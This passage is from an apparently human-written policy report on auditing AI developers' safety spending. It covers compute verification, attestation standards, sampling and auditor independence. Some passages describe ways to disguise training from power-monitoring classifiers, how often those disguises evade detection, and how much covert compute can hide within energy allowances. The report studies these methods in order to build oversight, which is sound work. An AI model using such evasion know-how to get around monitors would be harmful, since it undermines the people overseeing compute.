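An auditor could avoid that problem by measuring the electric current from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise by its weight updates. They also tested ways to disguise training, which made it 28–69% slower. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small updates with a lot of inference, and the classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time.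 Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that records only the permitted work and flags anything different. On one H200 running a small model, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. Adding 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold made the method miss one disguised run completely, with no warning that anything was wrong.

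This approach would suit chips that only serve customers. A research cluster runs new kinds of experiments all the time, so it would constantly either set off alarms or need new recordings.

An auditor might also prefer one power meter for a whole building to thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. In simulations, the method found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but in a small real experiment, training an equally good model with it took 93% more compute. Kimpson and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on a real data centre, and they warn that running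 evaluations in bulk could produce the same rhythm, so an auditor might mistake real safety testing for training.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that the two will become harder to separate as they converge. Reinforcement learning already combines them, because the model generates many answers between updates. On a power probe, this could look much like training deliberately diluted with inference.

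### What the work was for

Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would not show what share of compute went to safety, because safety and capability work both involve training and inference. A company can use the same software and chips to train a model to refuse requests for weapons and to train it to write better code. The two runs differ mainly in their data and in what they reward.

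The Shanghai researchers had 15-second readings from their clusters, but they still sorted jobs by the division that submitted them and by details such as the job's name, and they left some unclassified. That was adequate for studying how the laboratory used its chips. Under a safety minimum, however, the company would choose the job names and could make other work look like safety work.

Job logs are more useful as a guide to other evidence. A job's working directory can lead an auditor to the code, the data and any model that the job saved, and later jobs may show who used that model. If the company described a run as an experiment on a small test model, but a product team then used the resulting model as the starting point for its next release, the auditor would have good reason to question the description. The same evidence would prove little about safety training of a commercial model,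 since the result of that training is supposed to end up in the product.

### Stronger forms of proof

Some researchers want evidence that doesn't depend on a company's own records, mainly so that rival countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile large numbers of them.

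Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud then developed the idea of proof of training data, which would let a developer convince an outsider that particular data had produced a particular model. This could help with RLHF, because a company that had labelled a dataset as safety data in advance could prove that the dataset went into the training run. An auditor would still have to judge whether the data was for safety and how much of the run's cost to count as safety spending.

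Hardware could provide other kinds of proof. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data private and can confirm which code ran. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using one to protect meters that count a chip's activity. Network taps would measure the traffic between chips, which follows distinctive patterns during large training runs.

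The table draws partly on the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | That a saved model came from a declared training run | Would need changes to chips' built-in software |
| Proof of training data | Which data produced a model | Research stage, and needs the developer's cooperation |
| Trusted execution environments | That agreed code ran on private data | Available on recent chips, but may not withstand attacks by governments |
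| Sealed power meters and network monitors | Energy use and traffic between chips | Could be added to existing data centres |
| New chips with built-in verification | Potentially any property of a computation | Years away, if possible at all |

Expert views on the last of these range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

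A domestic law may not need any of this. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could start controlling the pace of AI development with essentially no further preparation, by using auditors who work inside companies with access much like that of privileged employees. This seems right for a safety share if the law gives auditors that access, because they can learn more about an experiment's purpose by interviewing staff than from a tamper-proof count of its operations.

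### Chips that are missing from the log

A job log covers only the chips its scheduler controls. A company could leave out a cluster in another country, chips rented from a second cloud company, or machines a team runs without the scheduler. Omitting capability work shrinks the total, so a company with a safety share of 23% could report 25% by leaving out capability work that used 8% of its compute.

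Gaps can also arise without intent to mislead. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI's internal monitoring had not covered some training runs. OpenAI later extended the coverage, as it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). That monitoring looks for misbehaviour by AI agents rather than counting chip-hours, so the gap doesn't mean OpenAI's job logs were incomplete. But an auditor shouldn't assume a system covers every chip just because the company relies on it.

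The best check is to calculate how many chip-hours the developer should have had, using records from outside the cluster. Suppose a developer owns 20,000 chips and rents another 5,000 for a full year.

| Item | Chip-hours (m) |
|---|---|
| Owned chips, from purchase and disposal records | 175.2 |
| Rented chips, from cloud invoices | 43.8 |
| **Expected total** | **219.0** |
| Jobs in the logs | 190.0 |
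| Recorded idle time | 15.0 |
| Recorded repairs | 5.0 |
| **Unexplained** | **9.0** |

If the developer reported 25% of the 210m recorded chip-hours as safety, adding the missing 9m to the total would reduce the safety share to 24%. A sensible default would be to count unexplained hours as capability work. The developer would then have a reason to find out what its chips had been used for, and the auditor wouldn't have to prove that anyone had hidden the hours.

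Invoices are especially useful because another company issues them. In case the developer withheld an invoice, the auditor could also ask cloud companies how much compute they had supplied. Payments in the developer's financial accounts could reveal suppliers it hadn't mentioned, including those abroad. For chips the developer owns, the auditor could compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and visit a sample of sites.

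Electricity bills can help auditors find whole clusters. At full load, 10,000 chips like those in Shanghai would draw about 4 megawatts, or roughly 6 megawatts including the rest of their servers. A company would struggle to explain that much power as ordinary office use.

Bills are much less useful for finding extra work on chips the auditor already knows about. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the same calculation can take different amounts of energy, depending on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings. An auditor has to allow for the highest plausible amount, and a company can work more efficiently and use the difference for something else. The most it can hide within that energy allowance is

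((a − b) × D + E) / c

where D is the number of declared operations, a and b are the highest and lowest energy each could need, E is the uncertainty about other power use, and c is the lowest energy a hidden operation could need. If 100 declared operations could take 0.8 to 1 unit of energy each, hidden ones take 0.5, and other power use is known exactly, the company could hide 40 operations, provided that its chips had time to run them.

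Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. They also found a schedule that could hide at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks, which include running the declared work again under the same conditions, the 116% limit fell to 5.9%. So an auditor should use electricity readings to look for missing buildings, and rely on job logs and chip readings for the work inside them.

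An international agreement would need a broader search. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes using intelligence agencies, supply-chain tracking and surprise inspections, and banning groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. A government overseeing only a handful of companies could more simply require each one to provide a signed list of all its sites and chip suppliers, with a heavy penalty for omissions.

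### Secrecy, privacy and storage

Even basic job records can contain trade secrets. A competitor could learn from them when a company started its next large training run, how many chips it used and which experiments came first. The public report could give only totals, while the auditor kept access to individual entries.

Chip readings such as temperature and power don't directly reveal a model's weights or training data, which is one reason Rahman and Tajdari chose them. More frequent measurements of electrical current carry a greater risk of exposing confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. Their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second, so an auditor could probably collect much less detailed data.

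An auditor should be able to check how much compute went to customers without reading their conversations, by comparing the number of requests with billing records and chip use. Checking that the company hasn't trained on customers' data is more intrusive, because someone has to compare that data with the training set. The auditor could run an agreed matching program inside the company's systems and take away only the results.

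Most of these records take up little storage. The Shanghai clusters' job logs had about 1.1 million entries for six months, which would fit on a laptop. Nine readings a second from each of 25,000 chips, at eight bytes per reading, would take up about 57 terabytes a year, which is little for a company with that many chips. But recording the current at the rate Kimpson used would produce about 315,000 terabytes a year. A law could reasonably require companies to keep job logs and ordinary chip readings for several years, and let auditors delete raw recordings of current once they had checked any alarms.

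## What an audit opinion on safety spending can say

Suppose the example developer reports $250m of safety spending, exactly 25% of its budget. It reached that figure by adding $135m of RLHF to the $115m it already counted, and project records and job logs support every dollar. An accountant could honestly approve the figure, because an audit tests whether the developer followed a definition, and some definitions include RLHF.

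Accountants call this kind of check an attestation engagement. The developer reports a figure, written criteria define what it means, and an independent practitioner tests it and reports to the people who will rely on it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many countries adopt, sets out the general international rules in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard covers audits and similar checks of almost anything except past financial statements.

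A practitioner can also measure the spending directly and publish the result. That would suit a regulator that didn't trust developers to classify their own work, but the practitioner would have to sort every project from scratch. SB 27's monthly compute reports look more like attestation, since developers would write them and independent evaluators would verify them.

### Three kinds of report

The sentences in the last column are invented, but they follow the forms that the standards permit.

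| Kind of report | American name | What the practitioner does | What the report could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Examination | Tests enough to make a wrong conclusion unlikely | "In our opinion, the $250m complies with the criteria in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | Review | Does less testing, and relies more on questions and on figures that look odd | "Nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the $250m is materially wrong." |
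| Agreed-upon procedures | The same | Carries out a fixed list of checks | "We read the approvals for 60 projects. In 57 cases, the approval came before the work." |

The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents American audit firms, says an examination gives the same assurance as an audit of financial statements. It thinks investors are more likely to misunderstand a review. That seems right, because a review's conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention" could mean that the figure is sound or that the practitioner didn't look hard. Under ISAE 3000, a limited assurance report must state that its assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, but a developer's press release could leave that out.

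The size of error that matters is the same for both levels of assurance, because it depends on what readers need to know, but the chance of finding such an error differs. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections* (2026) describes draft American rules under which a reviewer could learn about a company's internal controls just by asking, while an examiner would also have to use other procedures. A safety ratio needs the stricter approach, since a manager could change the whole figure by editing the table that links project codes to categories.

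A report on agreed-upon procedures contains findings but no opinion, so readers have to draw their own conclusions. This can be useful when people dispute the definition of safety spending, because a regulator might learn more from a finding such as "57 of 60 approvals came before the work" than from an opinion based on criteria it dislikes. But whoever chooses the procedures can leave out those that might produce unwelcome findings. Under American rules for reports dated on or after 15 July 2021, the party that hires the practitioner confirms that the procedures are appropriate (*More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures*, Journal of Accountancy, 2020). For a safety ratio, the regulator should write the procedures so that this choice isn't left to others.

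### Which standards would apply

ISAE 3000 has applied to reports dated on or after 15 December 2015, but a separate IAASB standard, ISSA 5000, replaces it for sustainability reports covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, *Sustainability Assurance*, 2025). The IAASB is withdrawing its standard on greenhouse-gas statements at the same time. A company that reports by calendar year would therefore first come under ISSA 5000 for 2027, although some countries have chosen other dates or haven't yet adopted the standard.

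ISSA 5000 might apply if a developer put its safety share in a sustainability report, while ISAE 3000 would better fit a separate report on compute. In California, a practitioner would probably use the standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, which based its rules for examinations and reviews on ISAE 3000. The AICPA is revising those rules, and Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) gives a proposed start date of 15 June 2029 for new engagements, so the first audits of a safety ratio could well use the current version.

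### Whether "spent on safety" can be audited

A practitioner can accept the work only if the criteria are suitable. ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics, which would apply to a safety ratio roughly as follows:

- **Relevance.** The resulting figure helps readers make decisions, such as whether to fine the developer.
- **Completeness.** The criteria cover everything that could change those decisions, including shared costs, the price of a chip-hour and what belongs in the total.
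- **Reliability.** Different practitioners would get reasonably consistent figures from the same accounts.
- **Neutrality.** The criteria don't favour a particular answer.
- **Understandability.** Readers can tell what the figure means.

A law that required 25% to be "spent on safety", with no further definition, would fail on completeness because it wouldn't specify how to treat the $100m of shared costs. It would also fail on reliability. The Emerging Technology Observatory's readers agreed only 75% of the time about which papers were safety research, even with a written definition and no money at stake.

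The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, directs practitioners in *AT Section 101* to refuse work when the criteria are too subjective or vague for reasonably consistent measurement. They can't offer a review instead, because a review gives less assurance but still needs clear criteria.

The requirement is arguably less strict than it sounds. The PCAOB accepts that practitioners won't always reach the same conclusion, and expects a wider range of reasonable answers for forecasts than for hard data. Under ISAE 3000, criteria set by law are presumed suitable unless something indicates otherwise. A practitioner might therefore accept the criteria in a loosely worded statute, at least until other practitioners began getting very different answers from similar accounts.

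If the law requires an audit even though the criteria are unsuitable, the practitioner can still do the work but can't state in the report that the work followed ISAE 3000. A badly drafted safety law could easily lead to documents that look like audit reports but don't meet the profession's standard.

A statutory list comes closest to being suitable among the five tests for deciding what counts as safety. Two practitioners with the same detailed list should usually agree, and readers can see what it includes. Its weak point is neutrality, because developers will lobby over what goes on it. A purpose test could also work if it relied on documents written before each project began.

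A publication test is probably even more reliable than a list, because anyone can check whether a company has released its code and results. But it is less relevant, because published capability research would also count. The net-effect and additionality tests would probably not be reliable enough, because both depend on estimates about which practitioners could reasonably differ widely.

The best criteria would therefore be a list, supported by dated project documents and a fixed percentage for RLHF. The percentage would be somewhat arbitrary, but practitioners could apply it consistently. If lawmakers couldn't agree on a percentage, ISAE 3000 would still allow an opinion covering only the spending that has suitable criteria. The practitioner could give reasonable assurance on the developer's $115m and report separate factual findings about the $135m of RLHF.

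### A clean opinion on a poor definition

The example developer's safety share was 4.5%, 11.5% or 31% under the three earlier definitions. A practitioner could issue a clean opinion on all three figures if each definition were written out in enough detail. The PCAOB accepts that a subject can have more than one suitable set of criteria. In its example, one company measures customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint, and another by how many customers bought again within three months.

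Under ISAE 3000, criteria that a company designs for its own report are unsuitable if they produce a misleading result. A developer that counted all of its pretraining as safety spending should fail this test, but one that counted all of its RLHF probably wouldn't, because that choice is at least defensible.

ISAE 3000 also requires that the report identify the criteria and that readers have access to them, so a careful reader could discover that the 31% includes RLHF. But most people would see only "31%, independently audited". If developers could choose their own definitions, audits might make the ratio more misleading by lending credibility to figures that can't be compared. The law therefore needs to set the criteria itself.

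### Checking one project

Suppose the practitioner selects a $4.2m project on whether models deceive their users. The developer says that $1.2m went on staff and $3m on 1.5m chip-hours at $2 each. The practitioner could check it like this:

1. Add up the full list of safety projects and compare the total with the accounts, to make sure that the selection came from the whole $250m.
2. Read the proposal, the budget approval and the team's early messages. They should describe a question about deception, and the file system should show that they predate the first job.
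3. Interview a junior researcher without the manager present, then someone on another team who used the results. Ask both what the project was for.
4. Trace the $1.2m to payroll and time records. At $500,000 per person, it should represent about 2.4 years of work.
5. Find the project's jobs in the job logs, add up their chip-hours and multiply by the average price.
6. Find out what happened to any model the project trained. If a product team released it, ask why.

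The practitioner then records whether the amount is right, whether the work meets the criteria, and how confident they are in each answer. They will usually be much more confident about the amount.

Under ISAE 3000, practitioners may treat documents as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise. This makes it important to compare records that different people control, since a forged proposal is harder to spot than a proposal dated after the first job. The developer also shouldn't know in advance which projects the practitioner will examine. At the end of the engagement, the developer's managers have to confirm in writing that they have handed over everything relevant.

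These steps test for overstated safety spending. To find capability costs missing from the total, the practitioner has to start instead with cloud invoices, payroll and chip purchases and check that each one is included.

### Sixty selections from $250m

The practitioner can't examine every project this closely, so they need a sample. Suppose they can tolerate an error of 5% of the claim, or $12.5m, expect to find no errors, and want 95% confidence. The usual calculation is

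3.0 ÷ 0.05 = 60 selections

or one for every $4.17m.

The 3.0 comes from probability. If 5% of the dollars were false, each randomly chosen dollar would have a 95% chance of being genuine, and the chance that all 60 were genuine would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence that less than $12.5m is false.

The practitioner samples dollars rather than projects. They list the projects with a running total of their cost, pick a random starting point within the first $4.17m, and select the project at that point and at every $4.17m after it. A $20m project will be selected four or five times, while a $500,000 project has a 12% chance of being selected.

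If the practitioner found one completely false entry, they could be 95% confident only that false entries came to less than about $19.8m, which is well over the $12.5m limit. They would then have to test more projects or refuse to give a clean opinion.

The 5% tolerance is also awkward for a legal minimum. The developer claims exactly 25%, so if $12.5m of the claim were false, its real share would be 23.75% and it would have broken the law. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners should consider whether an error affects legal compliance and whether it moves a result past a threshold. By that standard, a $1m error would matter here, and finding it would take 750 selections.

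A better rule would make developers leave room for error. If an auditor tested 60 selections and found no errors, the developer would have to claim about $263m, so that $250m would remain after subtracting 5% for possible error. Developers with good records could pay for larger samples and claim less.

### Disagreements that a larger sample can't settle

Sampling works well for finding projects that never happened, chips that nobody used and researchers who were working on something else. It is much less useful for the $135m of RLHF. About 32 of the 60 selections would fall on RLHF, and the practitioner might find a real project, real staff and accurate costs in every one. About 25 of those 32 would represent the $103m that falls outside dedicated safety data and training under the earlier split, and the practitioner could find 25 errors or none, depending entirely on how they read the criteria.

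Testing 600 selections would just repeat the same judgement about 250 times. To measure how uncertain the judgement is, two reviewers should classify the same projects separately, without seeing each other's answers. They should also get some projects that the developer didn't claim, so that they can't assume everything in front of them is supposed to be safety. Suppose they reach these results for the 60 claimed selections:

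| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A accepts** | 38 | 7 |
| **Reviewer A rejects** | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 48 of the 60, or 80%. But both accept most projects, so they would agree about 61% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, is

(0.80 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 0.49

which is slightly below the 0.51 and 0.53 for papers on ethics and safety in the workshop study by Gupta and colleagues.

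Reviewer A would accept $187.5m of the claim and reviewer B about $179m. These totals are fairly close because many of the disagreements cancel out. But the reviewers disagree about 12 of the 60 selections, which represent $50m, four times the error the practitioner was willing to tolerate. With a sample this small, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

The developer falls short of 25% under either reviewer. If it had claimed $340m and the reviewers had accepted the same proportions, its share would have been 25.5% under reviewer A and 24.4% under reviewer B, so whether it met the requirement would have depended on the reviewer. A regulator should want to know when this is the case before imposing a fine, and an ordinary audit opinion wouldn't include that information.

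Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right, especially if they trained together or work for the same firm. But the projects they disagree on would show the regulator where the criteria need improvement. The regulator could rule on those projects, publish its reasons and expect more agreement the following year.

### Whether audits make reported figures more accurate

The closest evidence comes from companies' reports on their greenhouse-gas emissions. Researchers including Brandon Gipper, Fiona Sequeira and Shawn Shi studied about 4,000 sustainability reports that 750 large American companies published between 2010 and 2020 (Gelfand, 2024, *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention*). The share with outside assurance rose from 16% to 46% over the period.

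To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each company's reported emissions with an estimate based on its industry and production. Assurance improved the quality of the figures by 26–34%, both for emissions from a company's own sources and for those from producing the energy it bought. More thorough assurance had a larger effect. Auditors helped companies fix their accounting and correct figures from earlier years.

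One problem is that the estimate can differ from a company's true emissions, so a company with unusually clean factories would seem to be reporting badly. Most of the American companies also chose to have an audit, and careful companies may be more likely to choose one. Florian Berg, a carbon-accounting researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, regards outside assurance as a sign that a company is serious about cutting emissions. But the improvement was even larger in countries such as France, Italy and Spain, where assurance was compulsory, so self-selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

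I expect audits to improve a developer's figures for pay and chip-hours in much the same way. We can learn less from the evidence about classification, because safety research, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, has no agreed definition. Gipper suspects that companies get more assurance on environmental figures than on social ones partly because the environmental figures are easier to quantify.

Corrections to past reports are harder to interpret. A study described in the Journal of Accountancy found that companies restated about 20% of their sustainability reports, in some cases to correct errors. More restatements could mean that the original figures were bad or that someone was checking them properly. Companies can also restate figures to serve their own interests. A study of large Australian companies from 2004 to 2020, summarised by the American Accounting Association, found more restatements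 where the chief executive's pay depended on social-responsibility measures. The changes often made the company's performance look better, particularly on social measures. A regulator should therefore look closely at a developer that revises last year's safety share, even if an auditor has approved the revision.

The most worrying evidence about a minimum ratio comes from pollution audits, where factories also had to meet a fixed standard. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. After the experiment changed the auditors' incentives, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. A regulator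 that received five audited safety shares of just over 25% would therefore have reason to repeat some of the audits itself.

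## Who is qualified and independent enough to audit

An accountant checking the $4.2m project on deception could confirm its costs and dates. Suppose, though, that the team had measured its progress by how many coding problems the model solved, and had tested for deception only once, at the end. The accountant might take both sets of results as evidence that the project took place, while a machine-learning researcher would quickly suspect that it was a capability experiment with a safety test added.

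Few AI researchers have learned to ask whether a list of projects is complete, to trust a cloud company's invoice over the developer's own spreadsheet, or to pick a sample that the developer can't predict. Those who know the most about training large models have also usually worked for one of the companies the law would cover, and may still own shares in it.

A safety audit needs both skills, but the result would often depend on the technical one. More than half of the example developer's $250m claim is for RLHF, and the only dispute about that portion may be whether it counts as safety work.

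### Three ways to combine the skills

The arrangement closest to existing practice is for an accounting firm to sign the report and bring in a technical expert. ISA 620, the international auditing standard on using experts, requires the accountant to:

1. check that the expert is competent and objective, which for an outsider includes asking about interests and relationships that could bias the work;
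2. understand enough of the expert's field to decide what the expert should do and to judge the result;
3. agree with the expert on the scope of the work and on who does what;
4. evaluate the findings, including the methods, assumptions and source data behind them.

The accountant remains solely responsible for the opinion and normally can't mention the expert in a clean report. ISA 620 covers audits of financial statements, but ISAE 3000 has similar requirements for other kinds of audit.

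Relying on an expert works well when the expert settles one input, such as the value of a mine. In a safety audit, the expert might decide whether $135m of a $250m claim counts as safety spending, and the accountant might not know enough to challenge the answer. The accounting firm would then put its name on a report that depends mostly on an unnamed expert.

In a mixed team, researchers classify the projects and accountants test the costs, with neither working for the other. ISAE 3000 requires the partner in charge to know both assurance and the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion, and hardly anyone now does. Researchers can probably learn about sampling and evidence more easily than accountants can learn to recognise what a new training method is for, so I expect the best leaders of these teams to be retrained researchers.

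American lawmakers have mostly favoured a specialist body that the state licenses or designates, which they call an independent verification organisation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a July version of one such bill. Before designating a body, a state commission would have to consider whether it could assess a model's safety, foresee its risks, employ people with enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. None of these criteria concerns tracing costs, so a body could qualify without employing an accountant. That is reasonable for judging models but not for auditing a budget.

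### What the new rules would have auditors check

California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026, along with AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before conducting a "covered AI audit" in the state. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define this as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The definition doesn't mention spending, but it could plausibly cover the systems behind a compute report if another law required one. SB 27 would require each developer to file a monthly report and have independent evaluators verify it. If SB 27 passed soon, companies might file their first reports well before the registry opened.

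Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed a law in July requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The law concerns catastrophic risk, and that standard would work badly for a spending minimum. A developer that spent 24% on safety would arguably have substantially complied with a 25% rule despite breaking it.

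A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. The organisation, too, would check how they manage risk rather than what they spend.

California's AB 1 would have the state place evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100m a year on frontier research and development, according to the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill and expects it to pass in similar form once lawmakers fix some technical issues. AB 1 is about catastrophic risk, but because of its threshold someone would have to measure research spending, at least for companies near $100m, though not divide it between safety and other work.

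The White House has asked for less. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord in September. They have now agreed with an administration task force, called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

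Two other schemes come from outside government. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for developing or using AI responsibly. A developer could hold such a certificate and spend almost nothing on alignment research. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, has proposed four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The institute designed these levels for claims about safety and security, but an auditor could in principle apply them to a claim about spending.

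| Rule or proposal | Who checks | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27 | Independent evaluators | Division of compute | Bill |
| AB 1 | Evaluators the state assigns | Catastrophic risk | Bill |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Compliance with other state laws | Enacted |
| Illinois law | Auditor the developer hires | Catastrophic risk | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed body the developer hires | Catastrophic risk | Discussion draft |
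| White House accord | Auditor the developer hires | Model safety | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certification body | Management of AI | Published standard |
| Institute's assurance levels | Outside auditor | Safety and security claims | Proposal |

Of the requirements in the table, only SB 27's directly covers spending, and it covers compute rather than money. An auditor could meet all the others without ever having allocated a shared cost.

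TechNet, a trade association, objects that separate state schemes could hold developers to conflicting standards. With a required safety share, one state might count the $135m of RLHF in the example developer's claim and another might not, so two competent auditors could report 25% and 11.5% from the same accounts. To limit duplication, the July version of SB 813 accepted audits prepared for similar rules elsewhere, but that would help only if the states used the same definition of safety spending.

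### Who pays and who appoints

Before the experiment in Gujarat, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator and 473 factories. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The regulator assigned auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
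- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59% actually did. The changes made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. The factories in turn cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a fifth of the typical spread between factories.

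Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Because they were the same people with the same training, the old system's main problem can't have been incompetence. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show, for example, how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat readings.

The incentive to please a client could be even stronger in AI than in factory auditing, where auditors have many possible clients. An auditor of safety shares might have only five, so losing one would mean losing a fifth of its market. Most of the arrangements in the table let the developer choose its auditor. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them.

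A state could copy most of the Gujarat design. Developers would pay into a fund, and the state would assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee. Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for evaluators of model risk so that they don't depend financially on any one developer. METR's unpaid agreements with Anthropic remove one conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator can still lose its access if the company dislikes its findings.

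The repeat readings are harder to copy because, unlike pollution, a project's classification often has no true value. Suppose a second team rechecks 12 of the 60 projects selected from each of five developers. If honest reviewers disagree about a fifth of projects, as in the earlier example, there would be around 12 disagreements in total. Paying auditors for agreement would encourage them to guess what the second team will say. It would be better to check whether the first auditors' classifications favour the developers in most of the disagreements. If the first auditors were no more generous than the second team, this would happen in 10 or more of the 12 only about 2% of the time.

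Financial auditing has had decades to deal with these problems. The PCAOB inspects audit firms, and at large listed companies a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, appoints the auditor. Yet in 39% of the audits the PCAOB reviewed in its 2024 inspections, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support at least part of its opinion. The rate was down from 46% the year before, and was 20% for the four largest firms.

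These figures overstate how often audits go wrong, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But they come from a profession with licences, settled standards and regular inspections. AI auditors have little of this so far. Four business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" when they opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. They have an interest in avoiding audits, but they seem mostly right about this.

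### Later employment and rotation

An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, even if the state pays the fee. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that California's rule on this weakened as the bill developed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which might cover an auditor who very recently worked for the company.

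A researcher working as an auditor could apparently approve $135m of RLHF spending and apply to join the developer's RLHF team days later. A 12-month ban on such moves would prevent this, but it would also discourage the people an auditor most needs to hire, since they could earn far more at a developer. The state could pay them for part of the waiting period. It could also hire researchers from one developer to audit another, but they might own shares in a competitor of the audited company, and that company would worry about its secrets.

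AB 1405 partly exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. Accountants and researchers on the same audit team could therefore work under different rules. For a spending audit, it would make sense to apply the stricter rules to everyone, especially the researchers whose judgement decides the result.

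Rotation limits how close an auditor can get to a company. US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. Five years seems too long for an evaluator who works in a developer's office every day, but replacing the whole team every year would lose much of what it had learned. Replacing a third of the team each year would be a sensible compromise, if there were enough people.

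### What auditors have a right to see

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what its auditor can see. Such access may be enough for testing a model, but it is much less suitable for finding capability costs the developer has left out of the total, because the evidence is in the records the developer has most reason to withhold.

The Illinois law gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The federal draft is more specific and would require timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records. For a safety share, a law should name at least payroll, cloud invoices, job logs and project approvals, and let auditors interview staff without their managers present. Otherwise, the developer could keep disputing whether each record was necessary until after the reporting deadline.

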